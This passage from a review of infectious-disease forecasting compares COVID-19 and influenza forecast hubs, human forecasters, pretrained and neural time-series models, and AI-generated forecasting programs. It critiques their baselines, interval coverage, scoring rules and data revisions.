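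Seven of 22 teams had a better weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the whole country. Six teams beat it at both levels, including the hub's combined forecast, which takes the median of all the submitted forecasts at each quantile, and LNQ-ens1, which also combined several models. Only these two did at least as well as the baseline in every state. The hub also tried giving more weight to models with a good record, but this did no better than the plain median.

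The prediction intervals were much too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and only LNQ-ens1's contained at least 90% at every level. The combined forecast's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of outcomes in the growth phases of the winter, Delta and Omicron waves.

Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks into growth, peak, decline and low points, using estimates of the reproduction number in each state. Forecasts were generally too low during growth and too high during decline. The study counted a forecast as clearly rising if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count. Such forecasts were most common for weeks when the wave was already peaking, which means that many models clearly predicted growth only when it was about to end.

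The baseline predicts no change, so its central forecast is wrong whenever cases rise or fall quickly. It still beat most teams in those periods because its intervals were wider. The hub based the intervals on how much case counts had changed in earlier weeks, so one large wave was enough to keep them wide.

Most teams' forecasts also did worse relative to the baseline in places with smaller populations. Chance affects small counts more, and few models made good use of data from neighbouring counties. This makes the forecasts less useful for local decisions, where they could help most.

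### Why CDC stopped posting case forecasts

CDC scored the forecasts as the outcomes came in, so it was clear early that the intervals missed too often. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the combined forecast's 95% intervals for the following week contained the reported count in fewer than half of the 53 states and territories. Well-calibrated intervals would have missed in about three. Coverage dropped again in later surges.

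CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron was spreading. Those forecasts had the worst average WIS of the whole period at every geographic level. In most places the reported counts fell outside the 95% intervals at all four horizons, including one week ahead.

Late or revised data were probably not the main reason case forecasts did poorly. Lopez and colleagues got about the same results when they removed weeks whose counts had later changed and, in a separate check, weeks with outliers. They put more weight on the lack of a signal that rises before cases do. Forecasters of deaths can use reported cases, which rise before deaths, and most death forecasts in the US hub beat the baseline. Case forecasters had no equally dependable indicator. Search, survey and medical claims data modestly improved forecasts, and results with wastewater data were mixed.

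They advise using case forecasts only alongside other information, such as admissions, deaths and estimates of current transmission. A good average score over 73 weeks was little help to a planner if the forecast failed when the hospital was filling up.

### What the neural entry shows

Microsoft-DeepSTIA, a deep-learning entry, was one of the six that beat the baseline both nationally and for the states. This shows that a neural network could produce useful case forecasts in real time, using the data available each week. But it did worse than the baseline in at least one state, and its 95% intervals contained fewer than 90% of outcomes at one or more geographic levels.

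The other models among the six were very different. LANL-GrowthRate, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, projected the growth rate of cases, and CU-select, from Columbia University, used epidemic equations. The list therefore doesn't show whether neural networks are better or worse than other methods.

Lopez and colleagues report that they could not measure the effect of the modelling approach, because teams described their methods only briefly and changed them over time. The models also differed in their data. Of the 26 models, twelve used demographic data, seven used hospital data and seven used mobility data, while only three allowed for changes in behaviour during the forecast period. If a network with mobility data beats an equation model without it, the mobility data may be the reason.

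LNQ-ens1 had the best results by most measures, but it is hard to tell why. It combined three machine-learning models, and the team chose their weights by hand each week after looking at the previous week's performance. Its success could be due to one of the models, its data, the combination or the team's choice of weights. The team also stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so LNQ-ens1 was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves. The study's relative WIS removes much of this advantage by comparing models on the forecasts they have in common, but raw coverage is not adjusted in this way.

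Researchers would have to run the same system with and without the network, keeping the data and everything else the same, to measure what the network contributes. Since a live season can't be rerun, they would have to test on past data, using archived versions that show what was available on each forecast date.

### People against models in Germany and Poland

People forecasting without a model of their own did surprisingly well in the German and Polish hub. Bosse and colleagues collected their forecasts through a web application every week from 12 October 2020 to 1 March 2021. The application's default forecast repeated the last count, and participants adjusted its centre and width. Of the 32 participants, 17 described themselves as experts, but most participants dropped out after one submission. A typical combined forecast drew on six people's predictions.

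For cases, the group of human forecasters beat the hub's combined forecast at every horizon. An epidemic model that assumed the latest reproduction number would continue did much worse than the hub two weeks ahead. All three missed the turning point in Germany in November 2020 and predicted far too many cases. The human forecasters adapted fastest, possibly because they knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules of 11 November, neither of which was included in the epidemic model.

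Human forecasters were overconfident. Their 90% prediction intervals contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Their 50% intervals contained only 5% of outcomes four weeks ahead.

For deaths the ranking reversed, and two weeks ahead the group's score was 26% worse than the hub's. Deaths follow reported cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can estimate better than a person can. A model that scores poorly can still be worth adding to a combined forecast if its errors differ from those of the other models. On its own, a simple model of the delay between cases and deaths also scored 22% worse than the hub, but including it would have improved the hub's combined forecast at every horizon.

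The study is a limited comparison of human and model forecasts. It compares people's combined forecasts with those of single models, and the hub's combined forecast contained only five other models on average. Only two participants submitted forecasts every week, and both co-wrote the paper.

### Fifteen models on forty data sets

EpiCastBench, the collection by Panja and colleagues from May 2026, covers far more countries than either hub study. It tests 15 models on 40 data sets, 21 of them on COVID-19 and the rest on diseases such as dengue, influenza and measles. For daily data, the horizons are 7, 14 and 30 days. The table shows each model's average rank across all the data sets for short-term forecasts, based on mean absolute scaled error (MASE), where 1 would mean the model always came first.

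| Model | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 2.04 |
| TimesFM | Pretrained | 2.43 |
| KAN | Network with learned activation curves | 5.66 |
| Random Forest | Decision trees | 6.04 |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 6.28 |
| DLinear | Linear | 8.79 |
| TSMixer | Feed-forward network | 9.00 |
| DeepAR | Recurrent network | 9.26 |
| TiDE | Feed-forward network | 9.32 |
| LSTM | Recurrent network | 9.35 |
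| N-HiTS | Feed-forward network | 9.37 |
| TCN | Temporal convolution | 10.13 |
| Transformer | Attention | 10.22 |
| Naive | Described as repeating the last value | 10.29 |
| N-BEATS | Feed-forward network | 11.83 |

The two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, lead by a wide margin. TimesFM ranks first at the longest horizons and Chronos-2 at the others, but the differences between them are not statistically significant. KAN and the two tree methods usually beat the LSTM and the transformer. Panja and colleagues group KAN with classical machine learning, but it is a neural network, so the table doesn't simply show older methods beating neural ones. The naive forecast has the highest median error at every horizon, but N-BEATS has a worse average rank than the naive forecast in this table.

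The pretrained models were not the most accurate on every data set. For 30 European countries, with data ending in October 2022, the LSTM's root mean squared error over the last week was 5,223 cases a day, compared with 5,983 for Chronos-2 and 6,201 for TimesFM. The naive forecast, at 5,328, also did better than the pretrained models. In Chile, where 71% of the daily counts were zero, DeepAR had the lowest MASE.

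The settings favour the pretrained models. Every trained network received 24 observations as input, which is less than four weeks of daily data, and predicted 12 at a time. Each was trained for 50 epochs from a single random seed, with the software's defaults for everything else. Panja and colleagues present the results as reference values and acknowledge that tuning could improve them. The table therefore compares pretrained models with untuned networks, which is useful for someone with no time to tune but doesn't show how well a tuned LSTM would forecast.

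The scores cover only single-number forecasts, so they don't show which model gives reliable prediction intervals. It is also unclear how many forecasts each score represents, because the paper calls its design "fixed-origin" in one place and "rolling-window" in another. Its error formulas cover one test period directly after the training data, which suggests a single forecast date for each data set and horizon. If so, the short-term result for Czechia comes from only the last week of May 2024, when there were hardly any cases.

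### A naive forecast that probably isn't the last value

A more serious problem is that the series for India almost certainly contain cumulative totals rather than daily new cases. The LSTM's error is about 1.1 million cases for an average state, but India as a whole never reported much more than 400,000 new cases in a day. By the end of October 2021, when the data end, India had recorded about 34 million cases, an average of 1.1 million for each of the 31 series. The scaled errors also imply an average daily change of about 2,000, which is consistent with a total that grows to 1.1 million in 554 days.

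An error as large as the total means the LSTM predicted almost zero. TSMixer, DeepAR and the transformer have nearly the same error, so the likely cause is a shared fault in the setup, such as training on unscaled numbers. Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which scale their own inputs, have errors of 529 and 549. At least for India, the comparison probably measures scaling more than forecasting ability.

The naive forecast should have done well on these data, because a cumulative total changes little in a week. India was adding roughly 14,000 cases a day at the time, or about 450 per series, so repeating the last total would have given an error of about 2,000. The reported error is 630,000, which is roughly the error that would have come from forecasting the average of each series since April 2020.

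Czechia shows the same pattern. It recorded about 4.7 million cases over the 1,542 days in the data, an average of about 218 a day in each of 14 regions. There were almost no cases in the final week, so a forecast of that average would be off by nearly 218. The reported error of the naive forecast is 217, while Chronos-2 was off by less than one case.

Judging by the size of the errors, the "naive" model in the benchmark is probably the historical average, although Panja and colleagues describe it as repeating the last observation. Checking the published code could settle this. If the model is the historical average, the benchmark has no last-value baseline. The pretrained models may well beat such a baseline, but these results can't show whether they do.

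### Seventeen networks on influenza

In June 2026, Jafari and colleagues published a comparison of 17 deep-learning models. It covers flu-like illness in ten US regions, not COVID-19 cases, but its set-up is closer to real use. The models forecast weekly data one to four weeks ahead, and each forecast may use only the data version available on its date. The table shows the mean squared error on standardized data for some of the models, with ARIMA for comparison.

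| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | Average, weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore (combination of pretrained models) | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on flu admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| LSTM, direct | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| LSTM, recursive | 0.121 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
| Chronos-T5-base | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| TimeLLM (built on a language model) | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
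| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |

MultiFoundationCore passes the outputs of several pretrained forecasters to another network that learns to combine them. It has the lowest average error, 7% below that of the best single model. The researchers who ran the comparison also designed MultiFoundationCore, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the result is consistent with those from the US hub, where combined forecasts have tended to do better than the individual models in them.

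Whether the direct or the recursive LSTM is more accurate depends on the forecast horizon. The recursive version is better one week ahead, but by the fourth week its error is 13% higher than that of the direct version. Comparing only their one-week forecasts would therefore have favored the less accurate model for planning a month ahead.

ARIMA matches the direct LSTM in the first week of the forecast but has almost three times its error in the fourth, when ARIMA is only slightly better than always predicting the average. The comparison has no last-value baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the networks' advantage a health department could get by just repeating the last observed value.

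The older Chronos models, which produce long forecasts step by step, did poorly beyond the first week. They had not been trained on influenza, while the LSTM had learned from many past seasons of the same series. Chronos-2 is not in the main comparison, so its first place in EpiCastBench doesn't contradict this result. Additional training reduced TimeLLM's squared error one week ahead from 10.4 to 0.34.

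### Why the baseline wins in one study and loses in another

Even if EpiCastBench's naive forecast had repeated the last value, it could have ranked differently from the US hub's baseline, because the two studies tested forecasts differently.

| | US hub evaluation | EpiCastBench, COVID-19 data |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Weekly | Daily in 19 of 21 data sets |
| Data available to the models | As published at the time | Files compiled afterwards |
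| Score | WIS, which includes the intervals | Error of a single number |
| Test period | 73 weeks with several surges | Probably the end of each series |
| Baseline | Last week's count, with wide intervals | Labelled last value, probably the historical average |

The choice of score makes a large difference when comparing forecasts. Suppose a city reported 1,000 cases last week and 1,600 this week. One forecast repeats last week's count with a wide interval, and another follows the upward trend with an interval that is too narrow. The weighted interval score (WIS) here uses the median and one 95% interval.

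| | Last-value baseline | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 95% interval | 350–1,650 | 1,050–1,350 |
| Absolute error | 600 | 400 |
| WIS | 222 | 305 |

The trend forecast has the lower absolute error because it is closer to the outcome. The baseline still has the better WIS, because its interval contains the outcome and WIS heavily penalizes the trend forecast for missing by 250 cases. Much the same happened in the US hub during growth and decline. Many of the losing teams would have looked better on a benchmark that ignored intervals.

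A last-value baseline is easier to beat on daily data, because a model can gain an advantage just by learning the weekly reporting pattern. Teams in the US hub forecast weekly totals, so they could not gain this advantage.

Results also depend on the test period. When cases stay near zero after a decline, repeating the last count is very accurate, while the historical average is far too high. During a surge, every method has larger errors and the width of the intervals matters more. A model's average score over quiet final weeks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have forecast cases in December 2021.

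Data revisions explain less of the difference between the models and the baseline within each study, because both used the same files. Revisions matter more when someone compares a new model's score on corrected data with a forecast hub's real-time score.

### Respiratory illness and hospital admissions

Because few countries still publish reliable case counts, most recent comparisons use other targets. For example, Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos-2 outperformed Europe's RespiCast hub in forecasts more than a week ahead, more clearly for acute respiratory infection than for flu-like illness. Chronos-2 was not trained on the task, which makes it attractive for a country without a modelling team.

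They report the median log ratio of the RespiCast baseline's WIS to the model's, which penalizes very bad forecasts less than the hubs' usual average does. Suppose a model's score is half the baseline's in 60% of weeks and three times the baseline's in the other 40%. The median makes the model look twice as good as the baseline, but if the baseline's score is the same every week, the model's average score is 50% worse. Chronos-2 may not have had such bad weeks, but the median would not reveal them if it had. The very small p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 67 test dates overlap and the 31 countries share many of the same winter waves, so the results are not independent.

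A language-model system also appears to beat a hub by a wide margin on US hospital admissions. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts each state's trend as one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. Its language model stays fixed after initial training, but each week the system stores its past forecasts and their outcomes, writes short notes on its errors and retrieves the relevant ones for the next forecast. In a replay of 81 weeks from June 2021 to December 2022, it chose the right category 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the same language model without this memory. After a new variant took over, it needed two weeks instead of five to return to its usual accuracy.

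The hub's combined forecast scored 33% overall and 14% during the BA.5 wave, when random guessing among five categories would average 20%. This comparison with the hub is much less informative than the one with and without memory, because the hub's teams were aiming for accurate quantiles. A median close to the current level counts as "stable" even if the forecast assigns a substantial probability to a large increase. The language model may also have learned from its training text how the pandemic later developed, which the hub's forecasters could not have known.

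The AI-written programs were part of a larger experiment, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). In each run, the system, ERA, searched through 2,000 versions of a program. For every part of the 2024–25 season, it chose the version that had done best in the previous six weeks. This sensibly kept the choice of program separate from the test weeks, but all the versions used admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025. The programs' apparent lead over the US hub came mostly from these revised data.

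ERA also rewrote eight of the hub's models from their short public descriptions. Six of the new versions scored better than the originals, which Aygün and colleagues present as evidence of the system's skill. Part of the improvement could have come from the corrected data, which the rewritten programs had and the originals did not.

ERA then combined pairs of these models and tried ideas from two AI research tools. In all, 14 programs beat the hub's combined forecast. The test covered only three forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025, after the winter peak. With dozens of candidates and so few dates, some would probably have beaten it by luck even on the original data.

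Ten of the 14 winning programs combined models, and two simple models appeared in these combinations most often. One predicts the usual level for the time of year, and the other predicts from the last six weeks, with the same coefficients for every state. The search often paired one of these with a more flexible method, such as a tree-based model or one that estimates the reproduction number. None of these combinations required a large neural network trained on admissions.

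Bracher and Funk report that ERA's revised version succeeded in real time in 2025/26. This is more convincing evidence because that version had only the same incomplete data as its competitors, but it covers just one season so far.
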